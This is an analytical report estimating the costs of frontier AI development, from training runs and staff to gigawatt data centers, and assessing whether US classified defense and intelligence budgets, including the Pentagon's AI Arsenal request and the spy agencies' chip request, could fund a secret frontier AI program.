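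The filing also lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The payments are spread over many years, so the total does not show what a lab costs in one year. About $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or comes from contracts that can still end early. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the 12 months after September 2026. That is well above the current yearly rate of spending on computing, so any estimate of what a leading lab spends is likely to be out of date within months.

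### Separating development from customers

A secret government lab wouldn't have to answer questions from millions of paying customers. AI companies spend a large part of their budgets on this work, which is called inference.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The estimate relies on press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year, so it is less reliable than the figures in the filing. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, which would put its R&D compute spending at about $8 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024.

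Anthropic's business has changed too much for the 2025 split to be a safe guide to 2026. In 2025, inference cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, inference would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $17.0 billion. That is more than the company's total computing bill that quarter, so inference must have cost less per dollar of revenue than in 2025.

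A reasonable assumption for 2026 is that each company uses half of its computing for development, as OpenAI did in 2025. Development would then cost about $20 billion a year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate and $25 billion at OpenAI. If growing demand has pushed the share down to a third, it would cost $13 billion and $17 billion. Either way, development at each company now costs more than $10 billion a year in computing alone.

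This total is consistent with cheap individual runs. Ten final runs at $253 million each would cost about $2.5 billion. That is 13% of a $20 billion R&D compute budget, close to the shares that Denain and Wu found.

### Staff

Staff are a large part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Cottier and colleagues broke down the development cost of four models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of it, including the value of company shares. Hardware accounted for 47% to 67%, and energy for only 2% to 6%.

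Chinese developers appear to spend less on staff relative to computing. MiniMax's staff costs in its 2025 accounts were 34% of its R&D compute spending, and Z.ai's were 39%. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion on everything other than computing in 2025, equal to 71% of its R&D compute spending, but that includes sales and administration as well as research.

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Excluding computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, expenses were about $5.7 billion. The company's adjusted profit figures imply that roughly $1 billion of this was stock-based pay. A government lab has no shares to offer, so it would have to pay more in cash, hire a contractor that has shares, or persuade researchers to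 accept lower total pay.

Whether staff are a major expense depends on the size of the program. If 1,000 people cost $500,000 each a year, staff cost $500 million a year. That is twice the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but 2% of a $25 billion program.

### What a data center costs

A program that can't rent suitable computers has to build a data center for them. Engineers measure large data centers by electrical power, because power limits how many chips a building can run. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025.

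Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, and cooling and other systems need additional power. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on data from individual sites, was $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. That estimate is equivalent to about $30 billion per gigawatt of the whole facility's power, and the two measures are easy to confuse.

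The $38 billion estimate can be similarly divided into about $24 billion for servers and networks and $14 billion for buildings and similar assets. This split is consistent with Epoch AI's yearly total of $8.5 billion, which includes operating costs. To convert construction costs into yearly ones, Epoch AI charges 24% of the price of servers and networks each year, and 13% of the price of buildings and similar assets. The percentages account for the cost of capital and how soon each asset wears out.

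Power equipment would account for nearly $6 billion of that $14 billion, leaving about $8 billion for the building, cooling, land and other work. The financial research firm Bernstein puts generators and turbines at about 6% of a data center's cost, transformers at 5% and backup power supplies at 4%, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Together, these make up about 15% of the $38 billion.

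Under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage, a one-gigawatt site spends about $0.6 billion a year on electricity, or 7% of its total yearly cost. The total depends much more on how long the computing equipment lasts. It is $7 billion a year if the equipment lasts seven years, and $13 billion if the owner replaces it after three. A government that wanted to keep up with the leading labs would probably pay closer to $13 billion.

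Renting capacity seems to cost more than owning it. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025, so its budget of about $17 billion is roughly $13 billion per gigawatt, compared with $8.5 billion for an owner. The comparison is rough, but renting should cost more because the equipment's owners need to make a profit.

### One campus: Lake Mariner

Lake Mariner, one of five data center projects under construction for Anthropic, will supply 378 MW to computing equipment. The developer, TeraWulf, has borrowed $3.2 billion for it at 7.75% interest (Hutcheson 2026, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*). Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings for an initial ten years and provide the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to support the lease if Fluidstack stops paying.

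The $3.2 billion pays for construction and doesn't include the chips. Anthropic is leasing those separately, from a company that investors set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips with $34.5 billion of debt. Lake Mariner's share of that debt, based on its power, would be at most $13 billion. Adding construction brings the total to about $16 billion, which is within the $14 billion to $17 billion range implied by Epoch AI's general estimates of $38 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt for a site of this size.

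The $3.2 billion construction loan is therefore about a fifth of the full cost. A news story that gave the loan amount as the price of the campus would greatly understate the cost of the computing.

Construction debt per megawatt also varies between the five sites. It is $7.7 million at Abernathy, $8.5 million at Lake Mariner, and $13.3 million at both River Bend and Meridian Arc. Some of the difference could reflect how much of their own money the developers put in. Together the sites have 1.43 GW of capacity and $15.2 billion of debt.

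Investors supply the cash for the chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic makes lease payments over five years, so it didn't need this money at the start. The lease payments become part of its yearly computing bill.

### Spending by the largest technology companies

The biggest AI spending figures in the news are usually the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reported that for 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion. In April, the expected total for the largest cloud companies was nearly $700 billion, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

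At $38 billion per gigawatt, $740 billion would pay for 19 GW, about ten times the capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But some of the money will go to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some to maintaining existing systems, rather than to new AI computers, according to Axios. The companies also serve cloud customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

They also cannot easily afford it. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that by the third quarter, capital spending at these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations.

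### Five program sizes

The costs above suggest five program sizes to compare with classified budgets. All five rest on the assumption that a government would pay about the same as a company. Secure buildings and security clearances could make a government program more expensive, while help from an AI lab could make it much cheaper.

The smallest program is a single training run of 10²⁶ operations, for a government that already has the necessary research. The follower program also trains one such model a year, but pays for its own experiments and staff. Its cost range is based on the ratios at MiniMax and Z.ai, which give $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion for R&D compute, plus 34% to 39% for staff.

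The next two sizes are based on what leading labs spend on development, excluding the cost of serving customers. The upper figure for 2025, $7.0 billion, is probably somewhat too high because it includes all of Anthropic's spending on staff and other costs. The 2026 range assumes that half of a lab's computing goes to development. It excludes staff costs, which is a reason to use the top of the range.

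The fifth is a data center that the government owns. It is one way to supply the computing for the other programs, so its cost shouldn't be added to their full cost. One gigawatt would be more than enough for the 2025 lab. The 2026 lab would need about 1.5 to 1.9 GW for development if its computing cost roughly $13 billion per gigawatt, as OpenAI's appears to have. Building a data center of that size would cost $57 billion to $72 billion.

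| Program | What the money buys | Estimated cost | Working figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single training run | 10²⁶ operations on rented chips, with no experiments | $0.12B–$0.56B, once | $0.25B |
| Follower program | One model of that size a year, with experiments and staff | $1.5B–$2.9B a year | $2B a year |
| Development at a leading lab, 2025 | R&D compute, staff and other costs at Anthropic's 2025 level | $4.1B–$7.0B a year | $7B a year |
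| Development at a leading lab, 2026 | Half the computing bill of Anthropic or OpenAI | $20B–$25B a year, before staff | $25B a year |
| One-gigawatt data center | Chips, buildings and power equipment | $38B–$44B up front, plus $0.9B a year to operate | $38B up front |

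## How is classified AI computing being paid for now?

As of late 2026, there was no public sign that Congress had funded the US government's biggest plans for classified AI computing. The Pentagon had openly requested $46.0 billion for FY2027, and the White House had secretly approved a request for another $9 billion for the spy agencies' chips.

The administration has been shifting $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner, and the National Security Agency (NSA) is reportedly spending billions on testing AI models. Technology companies are also using their own money to build computing capacity for government agencies, which then pay to use it.

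| Case | Amount | Budget route | Who was told | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0B requested | Reconciliation | Everyone | Published budget, April 2026 |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4B requested | Reconciliation | Everyone, but only the title and amount | Published budget, April 2026 |
| Chips for spy agencies | $9B requested | Secret request to Congress | Officials; which members of Congress is unclear | Leak to The New York Times, May 2026 |
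| Faster purchase of computing | $800M | Reprogramming | Officials; which members of Congress is unclear | The same leak |
| NSA testing of AI models | "Billions" | Not public | Lawmakers | The Washington Sun, September 2026 |
| Amazon's government cloud | $50B planned | Private investment | Everyone | Company announcement, 2025 |
| CoreWeave and Leidos's classified cloud | Not known | Private, paid back by customers | Everyone | Company announcement, July 2026 |

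These amounts can't sensibly be added together. They cover different periods, and some of them may pay for the same chips.

No public evidence links any of these cases to a secret effort to train a frontier model. Where the purpose is clear, it is mostly to run or test models that companies have already trained. But the list can't rule out a secret training program, because it includes only cases that an official published, a company announced or somebody leaked. The cases are therefore much better evidence of how the government can pay for classified computing than of everything it buys.

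### The Pentagon's open request

The $46.0 billion is part of $350 billion that the Pentagon requested through reconciliation, outside the annual appropriations acts. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the aim as large-scale, government-owned computing. Pentagon offices now buy separate clusters of GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, as needed. The tables at the end of the overview split the request into three entries.

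| Part of the request | Type of account | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, for the "AI Arsenal" | Procurement | $29.5B |
| Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs Pentagon networks | Procurement | $4.2B |
| DISA | Operation and maintenance | $12.3B |
| Total | | $46.0B |

The AI Arsenal would pay for hardened data centers at several sites and the first GPUs and supercomputers to go in them, according to the Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026). The Pentagon wants the buildings accredited as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are approved for handling secret intelligence. A Pentagon official told the news site DefenseScoop that the computers would support AI across the federal government as well as the military (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*).

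At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $29.5 billion would pay for about 0.8 GW, or less if hardening the buildings is expensive. If the computers did as much computation per watt as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a week. The AI Arsenal would be big enough to train a frontier model.

The overview mentions "a strategic training core" among the things the $46.0 billion would support, but doesn't explain what it would train. The phrase is weak evidence of a plan to build a frontier model, because "training" can also mean adapting an existing model to military data, which takes far less computing.

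The request shows the public what the Pentagon wants to buy but reveals much less about how it would use the computers. If Congress paid for the data centers openly, a secret project could later run on them with no chips or buildings in its own budget, which might cover little more than staff and data. Officials who wanted to keep a program unnoticed could find it easier to share an openly funded data center than to hide a new one.

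Even this open request is easy to overlook in the Pentagon's summary tables, because the AI Arsenal doesn't have its own procurement line. Its money is in "Major Equipment, OSD" (Office of the Secretary of Defense), an entry that covers a variety of small programs. That entry rose from $2.1 billion in FY2026, counting planned reconciliation money, to $30.7 billion in the FY2027 request, more than 14 times as much. The tables don't connect this increase to AI. The explanation is in the justification book, a longer document that the Pentagon also publishes.

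The AI Arsenal has no ordinary funding. In the justification book, the row for developing its strategy shows a request of zero through annual appropriations. For the whole "Major Equipment" entry, the Pentagon plans a total of about $1.2 billion in ordinary funding from FY2028 to FY2031. That would be far too little to replace the first set of chips when they wore out or became outdated, so the Pentagon would have to find the money in another account or ask for another special bill.

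DISA's part of the program has the same weakness. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* points out that the ordinary appropriations column is blank for the agency's $4.2 billion purchase, and calls funding so large an AI program this way essentially unprecedented in recent defense budgets.

Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* puts the agency's reconciliation request for operations at $12.4 billion, slightly more than the $12.3 billion in the table above. The difference appears to be $85 million for facility repairs, which the Pentagon lists under a different heading. DISA requested only $6.2 billion through ordinary appropriations, so the AI program would be more than twice as large as everything else in that request.

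The $12.3 billion is also far more than the new data centers should cost to run. Epoch AI puts operating costs at $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt. Some of the money is probably for renting computers from companies, since the overview includes "contractor owned contractor operated" capacity in the program. OpenAI appears to have paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt in 2025, and at that rate $12.3 billion would rent nearly a gigawatt for a year.

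The $46.0 billion could also cover several years. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, calls it a "multi-year" investment, so comparing it directly with a company's yearly computing bill would exaggerate the program's size.

### What happened to the $350 billion

The whole $46.0 billion depends on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, which it had not done by November 19, 2026. Leading Republicans had doubted for months that it would.

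In June, Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, called another reconciliation bill with defense money "really not an option", according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went to the Capitol that month to argue for the money. The request already seemed close to "unraveling" by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Hits Congress to Push for Party-Line Funding Bill* (2026).

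House Republicans proposed a much smaller package in July, with $60 billion for defense. The AI program alone would use more than three-quarters of that. The House then passed a budget resolution, the first step toward a reconciliation law, by two votes. Mesa reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (2026) that the Senate didn't vote on one before the November elections.

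President Trump renewed his demand for the full $350 billion on November 12, hoping Congress would act before Democrats took control in January. Hegseth called the sum a minimum. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) described the Pentagon's full $1.5 trillion request as "a long shot". Some Pentagon officials were reportedly working with congressional committees on a smaller budget.

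A week later, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He thought any smaller version would have to address the shortfall that operations involving Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Data centers would have to compete with those costs for money in the smaller bill.

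The Senate could still pay for the AI program through its annual defense bill. The bill's November draft moves nearly $69 billion of the President's reconciliation request into ordinary appropriations, but it can't include the whole AI program. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's figures, the draft provides $285.6 billion for procurement, of which $253.6 billion is for the Army, Navy and Air Force. That leaves $32.0 billion for all other procurement, including the Pentagon's agencies, while the AI program's two procurement entries total $33.7 billion.

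The $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal could fit in that remainder, but that would leave only $2.5 billion for everything else, including missile defense. The Senate is very unlikely to have intended that. It may have funded a smaller version of the program, and the final law could differ from the draft.

Even if Congress passes a reconciliation law, the Pentagon may be slow to spend the money. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had obligated only half of its money from it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee also warns that stopgap funding laws don't extend programs paid for through reconciliation. An AI lab with thousands of staff and yearly computing bills would find it difficult to operate on such funding.

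The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that without the $350 billion the department would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast" and would have to make trade-offs. He suggested buying fewer traditional weapons and more cheap autonomous ones. The Pentagon could still take money for AI from other programs, but Michael did not commit to finding $46.0 billion.

Meanwhile, the White House was asking for faster progress. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) describes two ambitious AI directives that the White House issued within two weeks in June. Directives can change how agencies use the money they have, but only Congress can give them more.

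### A public program with secret contents

The $350 billion request also includes $2.4 billion in FY2027 for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The Pentagon says the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", but further details are classified. Staff on the cleared committees can presumably see them.

This kind of partial secrecy is quite common and is not a sign that the AI program is especially unusual. The same budget overview withholds details of a $7.7 billion satellite program for tracking aircraft and a $3.1 billion space communications network.

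The $2.4 billion is close to the $2 billion a year that a follower program would cost, but that is probably a coincidence. The Pentagon could spend that much on many kinds of AI weapon or planning system without training a large model. The budget category, which is for developing components and prototypes, is also weak evidence of what the money is for, because the Pentagon put its entire $53.6 billion drone initiative in the same category, even though that initiative includes buying drones in large numbers.

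The label in the tables shows how an AI program could escape notice. The $2.4 billion is in a research line called "Multi-Domain Joint Operations", and the public can connect it to AI only because the Pentagon gave the request a separate title. Without that title, the line would look like a program for coordinating forces on land, at sea and in the air, and a search of the budget for AI spending would miss it.

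The Pentagon described a smaller AI request in the same package much more openly. It wants $500 million to demonstrate AI in areas such as cyber operations, intelligence reports and maintenance.

### The spy agencies' secret request

In May 2026, The New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the spy agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the story as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

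The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for data centers that could use the latest chips. Part of the $9 billion was for facilities that could support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which needs a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. Without it, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks.

Officials said the aim was to use models from AI companies. Although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the White House had allowed the NSA to keep using one of the company's models. That model could also run on older chips. An agency that was secretly building its own frontier model would have less reason to seek such an exception, although it might want both models. Chips that run models can also train them, so the agencies could later use theirs for training.

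At $38 billion per gigawatt, $9 billion would buy roughly 0.24 GW of data center capacity. That $9 billion is also 11% of the National Intelligence Program's FY2027 request. An increase that large should be visible in the published total if Congress put all of it there, but the request was the same as the year before. The money might be elsewhere in the budget, or the White House might have approved it too late to be included.

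The public doesn't know which members of Congress saw the request. The Times reported that the chip shortage had caused concern in Congress and the White House, so some members evidently knew about the problem. Congress had to approve the $9 billion, even though the request was secret.

It is also unclear whether Congress has approved the money. In June, the administration asked for $88 billion to help pay for the Iran war and other needs, including the Ebola response and aid to farmers, according to CBS News' *Trump administration asks Congress for $88 billion in supplemental funding* (2026). Its supplemental defense request that month included $12.1 billion for "Other Classified Programs". That would be enough for the chips, but no public source connects the request to them.

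Congress could also put the $9 billion in the classified annex to an ordinary defense bill, so it is quite possible that Congress has funded the request without the public knowing.

Rather than wait for the full amount, the administration was already reprogramming $800 million, which means moving money that Congress had appropriated for something else. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would pay for only about 21 MW of new data center capacity, though the same money could rent more capacity for a short time. Reprogramming doesn't raise the total budget, so it would not appear in the published intelligence totals.

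The congressional committees can block such transfers. In June 2026, the White House wanted to move money to the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft. The House approved a shift of classified Air Force funds but blocked one from the Navy, according to *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail* (Novelly, 2026). That case also became public, although some of the money came from classified programs.

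The agencies would not have gotten new computers quickly even if Congress had approved the $9 billion at once. Their classified data centers are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security rules, so Amazon and other suppliers would have needed considerable time to build them.

The New York Times story is strong evidence that officials wanted a large amount of computing, but its account of the request relies on unnamed sources. The White House declined to discuss the chip shortage and complained about leaks and "unverified claims". Without the leak, the public would probably not have known about the $9 billion or the $800 million.

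### The NSA's testing budget

The NSA has been fairly open about wanting to test AI models. In August 2026, a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has a leading role in a government program in which companies voluntarily submit models for testing. The NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

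In September 2026, The Washington Sun reported that the NSA was spending billions of dollars on testing AI models. The spending had been disclosed only to lawmakers. Outsiders can't check the amount, how much of it is for computing, or whether it overlaps with the $9 billion request.

Even $2 billion would be a large commitment for the NSA. It is 12% of the $16.8 billion the agency would have in FY2027 if its share of the budget were the same as in 2013, although it may also receive money from other budgets.

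Of these cases, the NSA's testing comes closest to a large AI program that most people could not see in the budget. But lawmakers knew about it, and the press found out within a month of the official's public remarks. The agency had also talked about its part in the testing program, so the purpose was hardly a secret, and the agency mainly kept the cost from the public.

To test models, the NSA would need computers to run them and experts to look for dangerous abilities, but it wouldn't need the long series of experiments for developing a model, which uses most of a lab's R&D computing. A large testing budget could still give the agency some of the staff and equipment it would need to develop models.

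### Companies that build first and charge later

The spy agencies already run most of their classified AI models on cloud networks owned by Amazon Web Services. In 2025, Amazon announced a $50 billion effort to upgrade its cloud services for government. That figure is Amazon's planned investment, not a government commitment to pay, and only an unknown part of it is for classified work.

CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI labs, is a newer supplier. In July 2026, it announced that it would put its AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for the spy agencies and the Pentagon. Its partner Leidos, a defense contractor, will handle security approvals and adapt the system to the agencies' work, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin argues that the main obstacle for such a service is security clearance rather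 than chips, though the agencies that The New York Times described faced both obstacles.

Private investment changes when the government has to pay. A contractor can borrow to build a data center and then charge the agency a yearly fee that covers the loan, operating costs and profit. The yearly loan payment is:

Payment = amount borrowed × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Suppose a contractor builds a 100 MW classified data center at Epoch AI's estimated cost of $3.8 billion, of which $2.4 billion is for servers and networks and $1.4 billion is for buildings and power equipment. It borrows the whole amount at 7.75%, the rate on the construction debt for Anthropic's Lake Mariner site. Repaying the cost of the servers and networks over five years would take about $600 million a year. Repaying the rest over ten years would add about $205 million a year, and operating costs would add $90 million.

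The agency would therefore pay about $0.9 billion a year, plus the contractor's profit, instead of $3.8 billion at the start. Interest would raise the total cost, but the first-year cost would fall by about three-quarters. The fee could also appear in an operation and maintenance account instead of a conspicuous request to build something.

The contractor takes a risk in this arrangement because Congress usually funds operating costs one year at a time, and the agency could lose the money before the contractor had repaid its loan. A lender would probably want the agency to promise compensation if it canceled. That promise is itself a government commitment, so the agency might need some money for it in advance.

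Federal budget rules also limit how far agencies can use leases to spread out costs. If a lease is in effect a purchase, the agency must count most of the cost upfront. One test is whether the asset is useful to other customers or was built specially for the government. A general cloud service shared by many agencies can pass this test more easily than a hardened data center for a single secret program, so a contractor would have trouble presenting a purpose-built AI lab as an ordinary lease.

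Private construction can be harder for the public to interpret than a line in the federal budget. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and a $3.8 billion classified data center would be less than 2% of that. Investors could see that the company was spending heavily without knowing which buildings were for intelligence agencies. The staff of the cleared committees would know more, because Congress would still have to appropriate money for the agency's yearly fee.

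The cloud route is also the best tested of these methods. The agencies already use it every day, and it doesn't depend on the stalled reconciliation package. It seems the most likely way for them to get more AI computing soon, although the companies would still need to be confident enough of future contracts to build it.

### Government loans to contractors

A contractor could also borrow from the government. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies and projects that strengthen the defense industry. The FY2027 request includes $20.0 billion for the office's loan program, to be used with $200.0 billion of lending authority that Congress granted in the 2025 reconciliation law.

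The office may lend up to $200.0 billion. The $20.0 billion appropriation covers the credit subsidy, which is the expected cost of the loans to the government after repayments. Suppose the office lends a company $1 billion and expects to get back payments worth $900 million in today's money, after allowing for defaults and low interest rates. The subsidy is then $100 million, and only that amount counts against the appropriation.

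If every loan had a 10% subsidy rate, $20.0 billion would support $200.0 billion of lending. Riskier loans would use up the money faster, so at a 20% rate it would support only $100 billion. At 5%, it would be enough for $400 billion, but the office could not lend more than its legal limit of $200.0 billion.

The budget can therefore understate how much construction a loan supports. A contractor that borrowed the full $3.8 billion for the example data center would need $380 million of subsidy at the 10% rate. But if the contractor's only customer were a secret agency, it would repay the loan from the fees the agency paid, so taxpayers would still pay for the building.

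The government would then be both the lender and the customer. If Congress stopped funding the agency's fees, the contractor might default on its government loan. The risk would therefore depend on future appropriations for a secret program. The lending office would have to understand that program before it could estimate the subsidy, so more officials would have to know about it.

There is no public evidence that the office has made such a loan. The Pentagon describes the program as a way to build industrial capacity and develop critical technologies, without mentioning AI data centers.

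A second proposal would let the Pentagon invest in AI hardware directly. The Pentagon requested $1.0 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which could also invest in energy and critical minerals. After FY2027, it wants the fund to pay for new investments from its returns and asset sales, so that Congress would not need to appropriate more money each year. One billion dollars would buy only a small share of a large data center, but it could be more useful as a stake in a company that raised the rest from private investors.

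The $20.0 billion and the $1.0 billion are in the same stalled package as the AI Arsenal. The lending authority is already law, but without more subsidy money, the office may be able to use only part of it.

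## Which AI programs would fit inside the existing classified lines?

A single training run or a follower program would fit fairly easily inside the Pentagon's classified research lines. A copy of a leading lab's 2025 development program would cost more per year than the B-21 bomber, so officials would have to give up something big or get new money. A copy of the lab's 2026 program would take up 43% of the classified research money requested for FY2027, and a one-gigawatt data center would take up 65%. Either would very likely require a budget increase.

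### The five programs as shares of classified budgets

The table shows each program's working cost divided by four budget totals. The FY2026 total includes planned reconciliation money, and the other three are requests for FY2027.

| Program | Working cost | Classified research, FY2026 ($37.2B) | Classified research, FY2027 ($58.7B) | Air Force and Space Force classified programs, FY2027 ($74.3B) | NIP plus MIP, FY2027 ($131.9B) |
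|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single training run | $0.25B once | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Follower program | $2B a year | 5% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Development at a leading lab, 2025 | $7B a year | 19% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| Development at a leading lab, 2026 | $25B a year | 67% | 43% | 34% | 19% |
| One-gigawatt data center | $38B up front | 102% | 65% | 51% | 29% |

A single run would take up less than 1% of the FY2027 classified research request, even at the top of its cost range. A program costing $10 billion a year would take up 17%. One costing $50 billion, about what OpenAI has committed to spend on all its computing in 2026, would take up 85%.

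The last column, which makes AI look the most affordable, is the least useful because much of the intelligence budget pays for staff and running costs at agencies that would have to keep operating. The three FY2027 budgets also overlap, so a program too big for one of them can't simply take the rest of its money from the others.

The FY2026 column is closer to current funding, because Congress hasn't enacted the FY2027 request. Hadley (2026) reports in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that a continuing resolution froze Pentagon spending levels through December 11, 2026. Continuing resolutions don't extend reconciliation money, so the usual rate for classified research would be closer to the $31.6 billion in last year's annual act. The 2026 lab would use 79% of that amount.

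The Space Force is the extreme case. According to the Department of War, it received $6.6 billion for classified research in FY2026, only $2.4 billion of it from the annual act, and has requested $17.3 billion for FY2027. A follower program would take up 12% of the FY2027 request but 82% of the $2.4 billion.

### How much of the money is free

Agencies have already committed most of this money to satellites, aircraft, contractors and staff. The amount officials could still redirect is therefore a better test of whether an AI program would fit than the total budget, but the public budget doesn't include that figure.

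Melissa Blakesly, an Air Force budget official, said that 94% of the Space Force's FY2027 request was for existing programs, Pflughoeft reported in the magazine Aerospace America. That leaves 6%, or about $4.3 billion, for anything new. If the same share applied to all of the Pentagon's classified research, $3.5 billion would be available for new programs. A follower program would fit within that amount, but the 2025 lab would need twice as much.

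This is a rough guide, since Blakesly was describing one service's whole budget and secret programs may differ. The 6% isn't spare money, because the Space Force presumably has its own new projects in mind for it. However, officials can sometimes add work to an existing program. If a satellite program already pays a contractor to analyze images, some AI development could plausibly become part of that contract.

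Long contracts reduce this flexibility. The Senate Appropriations Committee warns that multiyear contracts without enough annual funding commit a growing share of the budget and make it harder to respond to unexpected needs. The warning is about munitions, but it would apply equally to a secret satellite program.

Pass-through money is even harder to redirect. Without it, the Air Force and Space Force might have as little as $22.0 billion in classified money, less than the 2026 lab would cost.

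Canceling a program doesn't necessarily free its money. In April 2026, the Space Force canceled the contract for a GPS ground control system and the Pentagon published a $332 million request for the same system. That amount would have paid for an AI training run. But according to the Congressional Research Service, House appropriators responded by proposing less money for the program.

Congress can also refuse to end a program. The Pentagon requested nothing to buy the E-7 radar aircraft in FY2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would authorize $1.50 billion for it anyway, and the House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $1.55 billion. Secret programs have fewer public defenders, but they do have supporters among contractors and committee members.

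### What a $10 billion program would displace

Suppose officials want an AI program costing $10 billion a year, somewhat more than the 2025 lab, and Congress won't raise the total. Only two classified research lines are larger than the program, the Air Force's at $29.1 billion and the Space Force's at $17.3 billion. The defense agencies have $9.0 billion between them, so canceling all of their classified research would not free enough money. The Navy's lines total $2.8 billion and the Army's total $0.5 billion.

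It would take up 34% of the Air Force line or 58% of the Space Force line. Some of the Air Force line is probably pass-through money, so the cuts to the Air Force's own secret projects could be much deeper than 34%.

The public can't see what those projects are. Some better-known programs give an idea of the scale.

| Possible cut | FY2027 request | Share of a $10B program |
|---|---|---|
| B-21 bomber, research and purchases | $6.1B | 61% |
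| F-47 fighter | $5.0B | 50% |
| The Navy's code-named research programs | $4.6B | 46% |
| All Army and Navy classified research lines | $3.3B | 33% |

Officials could pay for the AI program by giving up a full year's funding for both the B-21 and the F-47, with about $1.1 billion left over. If they instead canceled everything in the last two rows, they would be $2.1 billion short. All four rows total $19 billion, which isn't enough for the 2026 lab.

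The cuts would recur every year. Pausing the B-21 for a year could pay for one year of the AI program, but the bomber's funding would have to be restored the next year, probably with more added to cover the cost of the delay.

Cutting the bomber would also attract attention. The War Zone noticed an apparent drop of more than $4.2 billion in the B-21's purchasing budget for FY2027 and couldn't determine why. There is no sign that the money went to AI. Reporters could spot the drop, even though the program is partly secret, because the bomber has its own published budget lines. They could not see a cut to a project inside the Air Force's single classified line, though congressional staff with access to the details could.

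The intelligence agencies would face the same problem. If they all split the program's cost in proportion to their 2013 budgets, the CIA would give up $2.8 billion a year, the National Security Agency (NSA) $2.1 billion and the National Reconnaissance Office $2.0 billion. If the NSA paid for the program alone, it would have only $6.8 billion of its estimated $16.8 billion budget left for everything else.

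A smaller program would be far easier to fund. The NSA could conceivably fund a $250 million training run by delaying equipment purchases or leaving jobs unfilled. That is 1.5% of its estimated budget, and no other agency would have to agree.

### Buying or renting the computers

The payment schedule can determine whether the same computing capacity fits inside the existing classified lines. The next table compares three ways to get one gigawatt, using Epoch AI's figures of $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and the roughly $13 billion a year that OpenAI appears to have paid. For simplicity, the capacity is treated as available in the year Congress funds it.

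| | Buy it all at once | Buy a quarter each year | Rent it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $38.9B | $9.7B | $13.0B |
| Year 2 | $0.9B | $10.0B | $13.0B |
| Year 3 | $0.9B | $10.2B | $13.0B |
| Year 4 | $0.9B | $10.4B | $13.0B |
| Year 5 | $0.9B | $0.9B | $13.0B |
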